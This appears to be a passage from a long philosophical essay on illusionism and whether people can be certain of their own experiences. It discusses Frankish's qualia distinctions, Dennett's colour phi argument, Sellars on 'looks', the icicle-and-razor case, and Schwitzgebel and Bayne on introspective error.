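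*A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes, 2023) summarises a dialogue by Frankish in which an ordinary person cannot say what his experiences have in common. To him, seeing blue is just seeing blue, and feeling pain is just feeling pain. Schwitzgebel replied that "consciousness" can stand for whatever the examples share. The ordinary person's failure to name this shared feature proves little, since most people who can tell furniture from other objects could not say what all furniture has in common either.

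### Classic, diet and zero

Most physicalists want a notion of felt quality that is weaker than the traditional one but still more than a disposition to judge. Frankish denies that there is such a notion. In *Qualia: The real thing* (2007), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, he names three notions of felt quality after soft drinks.

- Classic qualia are felt qualities that nobody can put into words, that only their owner can know, and that are intrinsic, which here means that they do not consist in representing anything.
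- Diet qualia are the plain "subjective feel" of an experience, which might turn out to be describable, public and a matter of representation.
- Zero qualia are whatever properties of an experience lead its owner to judge that it has classic qualia.

Frankish asks what diet qualia add to zero qualia. The usual answer is "a subjective feel", but he says he cannot understand what a feel is if it is not private, intrinsic and impossible to describe. A physicalist may reply that diet qualia only seem to have those features. Frankish answers that if "seem" means that diet qualia dispose people to judge that they have the features, then they are just zero qualia. If it means more than that, he can think of nothing the extra could be except classic qualia. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, develops this into the claim that nothing phenomenal remains once the three classic features are gone.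 If he is right, the woman with the coffee is claiming either something very strong or something an illusionist can accept.

One commenter on the 2007 post imagines a drug that makes frightened people insist that they have red qualia, although the usual cause of such judgments is absent. He thinks we would say that the drug made them misdescribe their experience, not that it made them experience red. His example suggests that people mean something other than "whatever causes the judgment" when they talk about experience. Frankish grants that the unusual causes may differ sharply from the normal one, but does not accept that this makes the normal cause a feeling.

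Frankish's argument is more a challenge than a proof, because he does not understand the middle notion and others say they do. If the concept of a feel is basic, as Schwitzgebel thinks, we shouldn't expect to define it in other terms. But a physicalist who gives that answer can no longer say what she is certain of in words that an illusionist would reject, and has to point to examples instead.

The classic notion has problems too. Frankish suspects that it combines inconsistent commitments, and Shabasson (2024) argues in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* that it is incoherent. He takes realists to think of phenomenal consciousness as a state that is like something for the subject, together with the subject's knowledge of what it is like. He examines four versions of this picture and rejects them all. If he is right, nobody could truly claim to have such a state, let alone be certain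 of it.

### No comment

Mandik thinks the claims of both realists and illusionists are too unclear to accept or deny. Illusionists say people's brains misrepresent their experiences as phenomenal, and Mandik asks what these misrepresentations represent. It is easy to say that a picture is of a cow and not a horse, but nobody has said what a representation of a phenomenal property is of. Realists can at least invite others to look inward and say they mean properties like that, though each person may find something different. Illusionists can't even do this, because they think there are no such properties to point to.

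Mandik also doubts that there is any illusion. Almost everyone who sees the Müller-Lyer drawing, in which two equal lines end in different arrowheads, sees the lines as unequal. But someone who has never studied philosophy looks at a patch of green and finds nothing magical about seeing it. So Mandik recommends "qualia quietism", which means answering "No comment" when asked whether qualia exist or are an illusion. He keeps the ordinary words "conscious" and "experience", and he allows that people can tell whether they saw that a piece of metal was hot or felt it. *Phenomenal consciousness so-called* similarly attributes many of the difficulties that Block and Chalmers raise to obscurities in the term itself.

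Frankish replies that the word does have content, which people pick up in what he calls the phenomenality language game. They think about how coffee smells, ask where the colour of an after-image is, imagine zombies, hear that colours are really "in us", and add claims about privacy. Children come up with some of these moves themselves. He does not think it matters that people need this preparation before the illusion takes hold. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show host opens a losing door and lets the contestant switch, and most people wrongly think that switching makes no difference. People need some idea of probability to make this mistake, but it is still a real illusion.

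Frankish seems right that the word has some content, since people who learn it then agree about which thought experiments are relevant. But a word with only that much content is poorly suited to expressing absolute certainty, because a person cannot be sure that a description fits her if she is unsure what it means.

### The taste of coffee on each definition

Suppose the woman says, "I am certain that I taste coffee," and means the taste itself, whether or not there is coffee in the cup. What would make her claim true depends on what she means by having a taste.

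| Meaning | What must be the case | Whether she could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "This, whatever it is" | Something is going on in her | Hardly, but she has claimed nothing about coffee or taste |
| The quality that coffee usually causes in her, another of the concepts Chalmers distinguishes | Her present state has that quality | Yes, if her memory of coffee is poor |
| The pure concept of Chalmers | Her state has the very quality she has in mind | Not if the taste is part of her thought, as he holds |
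| Avowal, as Wittgenstein understands it | Nothing, because she is expressing the taste and not reporting it | She could be insincere, but not mistaken |
| Nagel's phrase, as Stoljar analyses it | She feels some way in virtue of tasting | Only if she feels nothing, and "feels" is ambiguous |
| The examples of Schwitzgebel | Her state has the obvious feature that pains and dreams have and nail growth lacks | Yes, if there is no such feature |
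| Zero qualia | Her state has properties that dispose her to judge that she has a classic quale | Hardly, if she sincerely makes that judgment because of the state |
| Classic qualia | Her state has a private, intrinsic taste that nobody could describe | Yes, if there are no such tastes |
| "Phenomenal" as Mandik sees it | Nothing definite | The question has no clear answer |

Niikawa similarly examines the ingredients of Frankish's language game to find out what realists and illusionists disagree about. He counts a widely held belief as open to reasonable doubt only if there is a good reason to think it false. He finds no good reason to doubt that people feel some way when they have a headache, that they can attend to the feeling, that they experience colours and tastes, or that their feelings seem different from anything physical. He finds good reason to doubt that feelings are non-physical,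 or that they are private, intrinsic or impossible to describe. Illusionism is therefore plausible if "phenomenal consciousness" means something non-physical by definition, and ridiculous if it means only that people feel some way. Niikawa concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about which definition to use.

Much of this diagnosis is convincing, and it explains how sensible people can find the other side absurd, but it does not fit Frankish well. He denies that experiences have felt qualities "whether physical or non-physical", so he is not merely rejecting a definition that makes them non-physical. Realists and illusionists would also mean different things by the sentence that Niikawa expects everyone to accept. A realist who says that people feel some way when they taste coffee thinks she has mentioned something that a complete functional explanation might leave out, but an illusionist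 who says the same words does not think so.

Niikawa's standard is also lower than the one the woman with the coffee needs. A belief can be beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has a good reason to reject it, and still be false. People who say that their certainty of experience is unlike any other usually mean something stronger, that if it appears to someone that she feels something, then she does. Niikawa calls this principle controversial, because illusionists would accept it if feeling were defined modestly but reject it if feelings were non-physical by definition. Whether it is true also depends on what "appears" means. The principle is trivially true if the appearance is itself a feeling, but if the appearance is only an inclination to judge, a person could have it without the feeling.

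## Seeming, believing and experiencing

"Seems" and "looks" are as ambiguous as "appears". Suppose a woman looks at a blue dress in a shop with unusual lighting and says, "It seems yellow to me." She is not mistaken about the dress, because she did not say it was yellow. Philosophers disagree about whether she reported a judgment, a feeling or a reaction.

### One dress and three uses of "seems"

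The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1964), in *The Myth of the Given*, separates three things that the woman might mean.

She might be making a cautious judgment that the dress is yellow. In *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation*, Brogaard (2014) offers a test for this use of "seems". The seeming goes away when a rational person learns that her evidence was bad. For example, after a flood warning on the radio, it looks as if people ought to leave, but it stops looking that way once the station announces that the warning was a hoax. Once the woman sees the dress in daylight, it no longer seems yellow to her in this sense, even if she carries it back under the lamps.

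She might instead mean that the dress looks the way yellow things normally look. She can say this while knowing that the dress is blue. But she could be wrong about the comparison, because she is relying on her memory of yellow things.

Or she might be describing a felt appearance, meaning how the dress looks to her now, regardless of its real colour or what else looks that way. Chisholm argues that this use is different from a comparison. Applied to yellow, his argument is that "Yellow things normally look yellow" is informative. If "look yellow" were a comparison, the sentence would mean only that yellow things normally look the way yellow things normally look.

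Chisholm thinks that reports of felt appearances are self-justifying. If someone asks the woman what justifies her in thinking that the dress appears yellow to her, she can only repeat that it does. He cites Augustine, who wrote that no trickery could take away a man's knowledge that something tastes sweet to him. Chisholm also suggests an odd wording for such reports, "I am appeared to yellow", which does not imply that there is an object called an appearance. The woman could say it truly even in a dream, when there is no dress.

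The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach thought that a report without any comparison would be empty, like giving the look of the dress a number before anything else has the same number. Chisholm replies that this confuses thinking with communicating. To tell a friend how the dress looks, the woman has to relate its look to something the friend knows, but she may not need to do so to think about it. He also asks whether, if thinking about one thing always meant thinking about a second, thinking about the second would require a third. Finally, he separates mistakes about words from mistakes about things. A Frenchman who says "apples" when he means potatoes may be right about what is in the basket.

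Chisholm's reply explains how the woman could use the wrong word without having a false belief, and it shows that not every thought can be a comparison. But it does not show what she believes about how the dress looks if she is not comparing it with anything. Wittgenstein's diary keeper has the same difficulty with his sensation.

Other critics, among them Michael Thau, Alex Byrne and Mike Martin, deny that "look" has a purely felt use. On Martin's view, someone who says that a stick half under water looks bent may only mean that it strikes her the way bent things normally do. Brogaard answers that comparisons already depend on looks that are not comparisons. On her analysis, "The dress looks like a lemon" means

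there is an x such that x is how lemons look, and the dress looks x.

A dress can look the way lemons look only if lemons look some way, which is a good reason to think that the comparative use of "look" is not the basic one. But looking that way might mean affecting the viewer in a way that involves no feeling, so we cannot tell from the grammar of "look" whether a seeming is an experience.

### Pain and the missing gap

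Pain is the favourite example of philosophers who think that a seeming is an experience. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke contrasts it with heat. A person with a fever may feel hot in a cold room, so the sensation of heat can occur without heat. But he holds that whatever feels like pain is pain. In his 2016 article, Frankish quotes Kripke's conclusion that "there is no 'appearance' beyond the mental phenomenon itself", and John Searle's similar remark that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

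This is hard to deny if "seem to hurt" means "feel as if one hurts", but it is false on the cautious use. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer recalls a philosophers' example in which a blindfolded student expects a razor at his throat and gets an icicle. The student judges that he is in pain, then realises that he felt only cold. Kammerer accepts that this is an intuitive case of someone misjudging an experience. He thinks people cannot picture a student for whom everything is exactly as if he were in pain, although he is not in pain even for a moment.

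Frankish replies that Kripke and Searle's point depends on which use of "seem" they have in mind. When illusionists say that a woman seems to have a yellowish experience, they mean that she represents herself as having one, and people can represent things that do not exist. An opponent may object that she could not represent a yellowish feel without using something that itself feels yellowish. Frankish disagrees because he thinks that what a representation is about depends on its causes or its role in the mind, not on how it feels. Similarly, the word "yellow" is about yellow even when it is printed in black ink.

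Frankish can therefore reject the claim that there is no gap between appearance and reality without contradicting himself. The claim is obvious only on the felt use, and the dispute is over whether the felt use refers to anything. But his reply gives no positive reason to be an illusionist. He accepts that illusionists still have to explain how a brain can represent felt qualities that nothing has. He also concedes part of Searle's point. From the woman's point of view, there is no difference between representing a feel correctly and representing it incorrectly, and in that sense illusionists too can say that there is no gap.

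### Withholding "is"

A related argument starts from the fact that a claim can be made only so cautious. The woman can retreat from "The dress is yellow" to "The dress seems yellow", but "The dress seems to seem yellow" is no safer. It is natural to conclude that "The dress seems yellow" is about something too close to her to be mistaken about.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars had a different explanation. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagines John, who sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. John calls a tie green, and a friend takes him outside and shows him that it is blue. John then learns to say indoors that the tie "looks green". Sellars thinks John still has an experience that prompts the claim "This is green", but by saying "looks" he mentions the claim without endorsing it.

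How much John endorses can vary. If he says he sees that the tie is green, he endorses the whole claim. If he says the tie looks green, he commits himself to there being a tie but not to its being green. If he says it looks as if there were a green tie over there, he may not even be committed to there being a tie.

This explains why nobody retreats to "seems to seem". A person who has already withheld her endorsement has nothing more to withdraw, so her safety from error does not show that she has observed anything well. Frankish also accepts that people treat sincere reports of how things seem as final, but he explains this with a comparison borrowed from Dennett, in which a novelist has the last word on the colour of her hero's eyes although she has never seen them.

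Sellars also reverses Descartes's order. In his example, John needs to know what it is for a tie to be green, and something about good light, before he can say that a tie looks green. If Sellars is right, reports of how things look cannot be where people start in learning about colours.

The comparison with betting is weak because someone who says "It seems yellow to me" does claim something. Her claim would be false if nothing about her experience prompted the thought of yellow. Sellars agreed that something's looking a certain way to a person involves more than a withheld claim. He thought that seeing a green tie and seeing one that only looks green share a sensory element, and he later argued that the pink a person sees in a pink ice cube cannot consist of judgments. Someone who believes in felt appearances can therefore accept everything Sellars says about the word "looks".

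### Dennett and the spot that changes colour

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett takes the step that Sellars refused to take and denies that there is any real seeming over and above judging that something is the case. He invents a critic called Otto and shows him a pattern on the book's dust jacket in which people see a faint pink ring that is not there. Otto agrees that the page has no pink ring, but he says there certainly seems to be one, and he wants to talk about that ring. Dennett answers that no ring has the property of merely seeming to exist. Otto protests that he doesn't just think there seems to be a ring, there *really seems* to be one. Dennett replies that Otto has fallen into a trap: "There is no such phenomenon as really seeming".

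Otto then asks what is happening when he seems to see the ring. Dennett starts with a deliberate caricature, a little person who sits in the dark inside the brain, watches nothing, and has sudden hunches. One hunch is that there is something pink out there, much as someone might have a hunch that a stranger is standing behind her. Dennett then removes the little person, spreads the hunches over many places and times in the brain, and drops the assumption that they are sentences. This leaves what he calls content-fixations, events in which some part of the brain comes to represent something as being so and passes the result on. Some of these events eventually lead people to say that they see a pink ring.

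Dennett supports this view with a phenomenon called colour phi. If two small spots light up in quick succession, viewers see a single spot moving from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. As Dennett and Kinsbourne recount, Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it and published the result in 1976. The spot seemed to start moving and then change colour abruptly halfway across.

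The brain cannot determine which colour the spot should turn until it has registered the second flash, yet viewers seem to see the colour change before the spot reaches its second position. Two explanations seem possible.

- The viewer consciously sees two spots that stay where they are, and a moment later her brain replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. Dennett calls this Orwellian, after the officials in Orwell's novel *1984* who rewrite the past.
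- Her brain delays the experience until it has registered the second flash, makes up the movement in between, and only then lets her see the result. He calls this Stalinesque, after Stalin's staged trials.

Dennett and Kinsbourne think that nothing could show which explanation is right, because both predict that the viewer will say the same things and both agree about when each part of the brain registers each flash. The explanations differ only over whether the revision happens before or after the content enters consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that the brain has no single place where everything comes together, so over a few hundred milliseconds there is no fact about what has already entered consciousness. On their view, once some part of the brain has determined that a spot moved and changed colour, the brain does not also need to make a picture of the spot halfway across.

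Colour phi shows that a seeming does not simply record events as they happen, because what viewers report about the middle of the spot's apparent movement depends on what happens at the end. It also makes it less tempting to think that every detail a person seems to see has a matching detail in her head. But the spot could still look as if it moved, in the felt sense, even if no stage of the movement had its own picture in her head.

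The philosopher Taylor Carman makes a similar objection. A class blog post, *Orwellian or Stalinesque* (2009), quotes him as finding it "utterly preposterous" that nobody ever really sees movement or colour change in the display. He thinks people cannot choose between the two explanations because both are bad as general accounts of perception. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, argues that such evidence shows only that very small and brief appearances are indeterminate. There may be no exact millisecond when the spot began to look green, just as no exact moment separates dusk from night even though it does get dark.

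Carman seems right about what follows from the experiment. The argument from colour phi to the conclusion that there is "no real seeming" needs the further premise that a felt appearance must have its own exact time and place, and most people who believe in felt appearances don't need to accept that premise.

### Seeing what one does not believe

Ordinary belief and seeming can each occur without the other. A friend might telephone the woman and tell her that a dress she has never seen is yellow, and she would believe it although nothing looked yellow to her. People who have measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer drawing know that they are equal and still see one as longer. Brogaard quotes more everyday examples from Chisholm. A patient tells the eye doctor that the letters on the chart run together, and someone on a railway line says that the tracks converge, though neither believes that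 this is really so.

Ordinary sentences show the same difference. "The dress is blue, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd because the speaker takes back what she has just asserted, but "The dress is blue, but it doesn't look blue to me" makes sense. If the dress's looking blue to her were the same as her believing that it is blue, both sentences would sound absurd.

These cases refute the view that seeming is what Dennett, in his reply to Otto, calls "being of the heartfelt opinion". A woman who knows the Müller-Lyer drawing has no heartfelt opinion that the lines differ in length. The cases do not refute his account of content-fixations, because the visual part of her brain may represent the lines as unequal while she, as a whole person, believes that they are equal. But this makes the slogan that seeming is judging much less striking, since it now means that seeming is an event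 in the brain with a certain content. Someone who believes in felt appearances may agree, and add that the event also has a feel.

### Frankish's fire alarm

In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) develops an account that fits these cases better. He argues against the idea that people report their own experience with authority because they are directly aware of private mental colours and sounds. If that were so, he says, the brain would have to turn light into nerve signals, turn those signals into private qualities, then detect the qualities and turn them back into signals so that a person could talk about them. He points out that nobody copies a video by filming it on a screen when they could connect the recorder to the source.

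In Frankish's alternative, a stimulus that wins the brain's attention sets off reactions in the systems for belief, desire, emotion, memory, decision and speech, and also in heartbeat, breathing and digestion. Dennett called this "fame in the brain". Frankish holds that the experience is the sum of these reactions, not a further result of them, so to see yellow is to undergo the reactions that yellow things normally set off.

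Under odd lighting, a blue dress may trigger the pattern of reactions that yellow things normally trigger, and then it seems yellow. A person's history shapes her reactions, so the same dress may affect two people slightly differently. For example, someone who gets violently ill from bananas may react a little differently to everything yellow.

Afterimages are the test case for separating belief from seeming. If a man stares at a patch of deep purple-blue for a minute and then looks at a white wall, the wall looks yellow, because his eyes have temporarily become more sensitive to yellow. Suppose he knows this and doesn't believe the wall is yellow. Frankish says that in a sense the man still thinks it is yellow, because his visual system goes on reacting as if it were. The man expresses this by saying that the wall seems yellow. On this account, the seeming is the pattern of automatic reactions,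 rather than his considered belief or a private yellow quality.

Frankish then explains why the pattern seems simpler to its owner than it is. The brain monitors its own reactions well enough to sort them by similarity, placing the pattern for yellow closer to the one for orange than to the one for blue. This lets a person who has tasted a new fruit warn others that it is bitter. The brain needs only a rough sketch of each pattern to do this. Frankish expects a creature that relies on such sketches to feel that things affect it powerfully in ways it cannot put into words, and to mistake a complicated set of reactions for a single inner quality.

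On Frankish's view, the colour itself is a property of the dress, but we pick it out by its effect on people. Chemically different substances are all poisons because they do the same kind of harm. Similarly, different surfaces are all yellow because they set off the same reactions in most people in normal light.

Frankish gives two reasons why others accept the woman's word about how the dress seems. First, nobody is better placed to say how things affect her. Second, her reactions to yellow include a tendency to think and say that the thing is yellow, or at least seems yellow, so when she sincerely says this, she is both reporting her reactions and displaying one of them. Frankish compares this to a fire alarm that goes off by playing a recording of someone shouting, "The fire alarm is going off!" The recording cannot be wrong, because playing it is what the alarm does when it goes off.

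These reasons support different kinds of authority. Being well placed is an ordinary advantage, like the one people have over strangers when describing their own kitchens, and it can fail. Frankish accepts that the brain's monitoring could malfunction. And if scientists learned to measure a person's reactions more accurately than her own brain does, they would sometimes be entitled to correct her, and her reports would no longer be incorrigible.

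Frankish's comparison with the alarm explains why the woman's report cannot be false, but only in the way that Schwitzgebel's "I'm speaking" cannot be false. Being unable to go wrong in this way does not make her a good observer of her own mind.

The comparison is also inexact, because the recording is all there is to the alarm's going off, while the report is only one part of the reaction to yellow. If an alarm normally rings bells, unlocks the doors and plays the recording, but a fault makes it play only the recording, it is not obvious that the alarm is going off. Similarly, the woman might sincerely say that the dress seems yellow while having the memories, emotions and comparisons that orange things set off in her. She would then have one part of the reaction to yellow but lack most of it. Frankish could say that what she is inclined to report counts for more than everything else, but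 then her authority would come from his definition of "seems" and not from anything she knows. If he doesn't say this, she can be wrong about how the dress seems to her.

So on Frankish's account, we keep much of our everyday authority about our own minds, but we cannot be certain of a felt quality. He does not regard this as a loss, because he thinks there is no such quality.

### An illusion of experience

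Many people think that illusionism refutes itself, because an illusion is already an experience. Written out, the objection is short.

1. If it is an illusion that people have felt experiences, then it seems to people that they have them.
2. Whenever something seems to a person to be so, she has a felt experience.
3. So people have felt experiences.

Frankish denies the second step. He says illusionists offer a new account of illusions as well as of consciousness. On this account, to be under an illusion is to react as one would to the real thing. A person under the illusion that she is directly aware of inner qualities has the reactions that such awareness would produce, including a firm belief that she has it. The illusion of experience is then a set of reactions that involves no felt experience at any stage.

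In his 2016 article, Frankish says that in any illusionist theory, the representations that make people think they have felt qualities must not have felt qualities themselves, or the theory would assume what it denies. He also mentions an alternative that the philosopher Derk Pereboom defends, in which the representations might appear to have a feel and this too might be an illusion. Pereboom argues that this does not start an endless series of illusions. The series can stop, for instance, when the person stops looking inward. Her representation of the yellow look needs to appear to her in some way only if she attends to that representation, and nobody attends to her own attending for very long.

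A common reply is that seeming cannot consist only of beliefs. If the woman believes that the dress seems yellow to her, there must be some seeming for her belief to be about. If that seeming is only another belief, then that belief must also be about some seeming, and so on until we reach an actual experience.

One of Dennett's remarks to Otto does leave him open to this rejoinder. He says there is no difference between judging that something seems pink to you and its really seeming pink to you. Taken literally, this makes a seeming a judgment about a seeming, which would be a judgment about a judgment, and so on without end. His other formula, that seeming is judging that something is the case, avoids this regress because the judgment is then about the page.

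The rejoinder has less force against Frankish, because his account includes more than beliefs. The woman's belief about how the dress seems is caused by her reactions to the dress, which are caused by the light that reaches her eyes. The rejoinder is right that something other than belief must ultimately cause such beliefs, but it doesn't follow that this thing is felt. A child's belief about Father Christmas is also caused by other things, such as presents and parents, and not by Father Christmas himself.

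Even readers who accept this logic often find that it changes little. The blogger jacktlab, in *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*, grants that illusionism is consistent. He can also see how a brain without free will might feel free, and how a series of separate moments might feel like one lasting self. But he cannot see how his feeling of having experiences could be an illusion, because that feeling seems to be an experience. In June 2026 he added that he gives illusionism a probability of about 60 per cent, and that this puzzle keeps him from going to 80 or 90.

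Kammerer thinks that illusionists have underrated this difficulty, which involves more than strong conviction. He is extremely confident that he has two hands, yet he can easily imagine that he is hallucinating them. But when he tries to imagine that he seems to have an experience of red and has none, he cannot form a clear idea of the situation. He doesn't think this proves illusionism false, but he thinks an illusionist theory has to explain this fact about people, since no ordinary illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, presents the same difficulty.

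Frankish asks the reader to imagine that the inner show of felt qualities exists and has effects, such as the beliefs and reports that people base on it, and then to imagine all those effects without the show. The result is the illusionist's view of consciousness. A realist such as Chalmers can imagine this easily, because it sounds to him like the description of a zombie. The exercise therefore persuades only people already inclined to agree, though it does show that illusionism is consistent. The realist answers that the description is consistent but false of her, because she has the yellow look in front of her. A zombie in the same shop would give the same answer with the same conviction. For the realist's answer to carry more weight than the zombie's, it has to rest on something other than her conviction, such as a relation to the yellow look that a zombie could not have.

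## Whether people are ever wrong about their own experience

If people often misjudge what they are experiencing, their relation to their own experience does not protect them from error in general, though it might still protect them from some errors. Vaughan's list separated mistakenly believing that one feels something from being wrong about the broad kind of experience or its cause. A woman with a headache could also be wrong about its details, such as whether it throbs.

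Almost everyone accepts that people are sometimes wrong about what causes their experiences. People who claim a special certainty care most about whether they are having an experience at all, and many also claim to be certain what broad kind of experience it is.

Peter Langland-Hassan's *Pain and Incorrigibility* distinguishes two possible errors about pain. A false positive is a belief that one is in pain when one is not, and a false negative is a belief that one is not in pain when one is.

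### The razor and the icicle

In *Introspective Awareness of Sensations*, Christopher Hill describes a blindfolded student who mistakes an icicle for a razor during a fraternity initiation. The student cries out and believes for a split second that he is in pain, until he attends to the sensation and decides that it is cold. Hill treats this as a real mistake about pain. The story comes from the philosopher Rogers Albritton, who told it in a seminar.

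Hill explains the student's mistake by distinguishing two kinds of error. Some errors come from poor information, as when a square tower looks round from a distance and a person calls it round. Hill thinks this cannot happen with sensations, because he too sees no gap between how they appear and how they are. But people also make mistakes when they have all the information they need, because they are hurried, distracted, or expecting something else. Someone who expects to see a twelve-sided figure may judge that her visual sensation has twelve sides when it has eleven. Similarly, the student expected pain, so he applied the concept too quickly. If Hill is right, the student wrongly judged that he was in pain, which is an error about the broad kind of his experience, but he was right that he felt something.

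The student may instead have felt real pain for a moment. The icicle did not cut his throat, but people can feel pain without an injury, as amputees do when a missing limb seems to hurt. On this reading, his first judgment was true, and he was mistaken about the past when he decided a second later that he had felt only cold.

Some experiments make a brief real pain more plausible. In the thermal grill illusion, harmless warm and cool temperatures feel painful when combined, and Ehmsen et al. (2024) found in *Uncertainty in Thermosensory Expectations* that people's expectations directly changed how much pain they perceived. Aarhus University's *Not knowing what to expect can make pain feel worse* describes a case close to Albritton's, in which a blindfolded person who unknowingly touches a warm pan feels more pain than someone who knows what it is, even if the pan is too cool to do harm.

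*In search of conditioned pain* (2023) tested whether expectation alone can cause pain. The researchers trained people to expect a painful stimulus after one signal but not after another, then counted how often they reported the stimulus when none came. The first experiment, with 23 people, found no evidence that the signal alone produced pain. Two later versions, with 28 and 21 people, found some evidence, and the researchers concluded that such pain may exist but is probably rare. These results cannot settle what happened to the student, because the researchers relied on reports, and a participant who reports pain when nothing has touched her may have felt pain or misjudged what she felt.

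Langland-Hassan mentions a dental patient who cries out although the dentist has already removed the nerve. He accepts that fear might have caused a real pain. But a defender of infallibility must claim that a real pain occurs every time someone believes she is in pain, and Langland-Hassan doubts that beliefs have so much power over sensations.

Langland-Hassan finds a different defence more promising, on which a sensation counts as pain only when the person who has it judges it unpleasant. Two people move their hands towards a fire at the same speed and have the same sensations, but one says that it hurts while the other still finds the heat pleasant. He thinks it is natural to say that only the first is in pain. The judgment "I am in pain" would then make itself true, and the student would have been in pain for as long as he found the sensation unpleasant. *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter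 Be Itself?* (Goldstick 2023) also defends infallibility about whether one is in pain, by arguing that a belief can sometimes be a desire.

Langland-Hassan accepts that his proposal would count nausea as a kind of pain. The proposal raises a bigger problem for people who want to be certain of a felt quality. If the two people at the fire feel the same thing and only one of them is in pain, then being certain that you are in pain is not the same as being certain of how anything feels.

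In *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty*, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that a person who mistakes cold for pain is like someone who knows exactly what gnocchi are made of but wrongly calls them pasta. Such a person is wrong only about what the category covers. The comparison doesn't quite fit the student, who knows what counts as pain. He is more like a diner who glimpses something under the sauce and mistakes it for pasta. But Schwarz seems right that the student misclassified a sensation he really had.

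### Peripheral vision, anger and thought

Schwitzgebel thinks people also make large mistakes about their experience when they are calm and attentive. In his 2007 paper, he describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and cannot find it, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. If he did feel angry, he failed to detect a broad kind of experience. His face may instead have shown an anger he was not feeling, but Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such case.

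His second example concerns the details of visual experience. Most people he asks say they see a wide area clearly at any moment, perhaps thirty degrees or more across. To test this, he borrows a demonstration from Dennett. A person stares straight ahead, holds a playing card at arm's length out of view, and slowly moves it towards the centre of her vision. She has to bring it very close to the centre before she can tell a jack from a queen, because the eye sees fine detail only in an area about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length.

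The card test measures what people can see, and a person might overestimate her eyesight without misjudging her experience. Schwitzgebel therefore asks people to keep their eyes on one point while they attend to what lies around it. Most conclude that their experience is much less clear away from that point, and admit that they were wrong before. He suspects they made the mistake by looking at one object after another, such as the stapler and then the pen, finding each clear, and concluding that both had been clear all along.

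The third example concerns whether a whole category of experience exists. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar in Santa Cruz spent a week discussing whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the mental images and inner speech that go with it. In a vote at the end, seventeen said it does and eight said it does not. Either the eight had failed to notice something they presumably experience all day long, or the seventeen believed they had a kind of experience that does not exist.

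Schwitzgebel does not need to know which side is mistaken. His argument fails only if people's experiences differ as much as their descriptions do. He doubts that they do because people rarely differ that much in other ways, and he gives the example of human livers, which vary in size but are never made of rubber.

Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that people are generally poor judges of their current experience, though he concedes that it is hard to go badly wrong about a vivid pain or a bright colour in the centre of view. He thinks it is unfair to judge introspection by these cases alone, and adds that it is just as hard to be wrong about the chair one is sitting on. He suspects that people are so confident about their experience because nobody scolds them for getting it wrong.

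### Bayne's reply

In *Introspective Insecurity*, Tim Bayne answers that judging introspection only by the hard cases is equally unfair. He thinks we should first find out what makes some cases hard, and he goes through Schwitzgebel's examples one by one.

- Emotions may be hard to describe because everyday words do not fit them. Boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend, so that a person who cannot say which of them she feels is not overlooking anything.
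- The belief that a wide area looks clear is a general belief that people build up over time. When someone holds a card slightly off centre and reports how it looks now, she says that it looks blurred, which is correct. Schwitzgebel relies on such reports to show that the general belief is false.
- The philosophers in Santa Cruz may have disagreed about words. Some may have been willing to call a thought "felt" where others reserved the word for sensations.

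Bayne's second answer is the most convincing of his three, because the evidence against the general belief consists of introspective reports that everybody trusts. His third is weaker. Schwitzgebel says he is tempted to treat the dispute about thought as verbal until he tries the introspection himself and finds that he is unsure of the answer.

Bayne also distinguishes the ability to pick out an experience from the ability to say what kind it is, and both matter for certainty. A person can pick out a bird against the sky as "that thing there" without recognising it as a bird. Similarly, she may be able to pick out one of her experiences, and wish it would stop, without being able to say what kind it is. Bayne thinks that creatures capable of introspection can usually pick out their experiences, but he gives less support to the idea that they can always say what kind they are. The student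 at the initiation had no trouble picking out the sensation at his throat.

On his account, some judgments about experience are safer because people can check them against the world. A woman who judges that she is having an experience of a red tomato is normally also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her. If she only imagines a tomato, she has no second judgment to compare with the first. People are also much less sure how to describe their mental images, as this account would predict.

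Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, accepts doubts about peripheral vision and about thought without images, but says they do not apply to an experience a person is attending to now. When she reflects on feeling angry, she says, she knows for sure that she is angry and not languid. The icicle case is a problem for this claim, since the student was presumably attending to his throat when he mistook cold for pain. Balog could answer that he was attending to the razor he imagined, or that the pain was real. But she would still need a way to tell whether someone is attending to their experience in the right way that does not depend on whether their judgment was correct.

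### Changes that people do not notice

In many experiments, people overlook large changes in front of them, a failure psychologists call change blindness. In *To See or Not to See* (1997), Rensink, O'Regan and Clark alternated two versions of a photograph, with a very short blank between them, until viewers spotted the difference. Viewers needed about five seconds on average when the change affected something central to the scene and about eleven when it affected something marginal. Without the blank, they needed about one second.

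Frankish uses change blindness to argue against the idea that people are directly aware of inner colours. Suppose a car in a picture turns from red to green and the viewer does not notice. If her inner colour also changed, she was wrong about it. If it stayed red until she noticed, then the change in her inner colour came after the noticing it was supposed to explain. He raises the same difficulty about someone who looks straight at a pickle jar in the fridge and fails to see it.

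A defender of inner colours can accept, without giving up much, that the viewer's experience changed and she didn't notice. To notice the change, she has to remember the earlier colour and compare it with the present one, so she could be right at each moment about how the car looks and still miss the difference. But this reply applies only when she has an opinion about how the car looks, and most viewers probably have none. The experiments therefore count against the claim that experiences are self-intimating more than against the claim that judgments about them are infallible.

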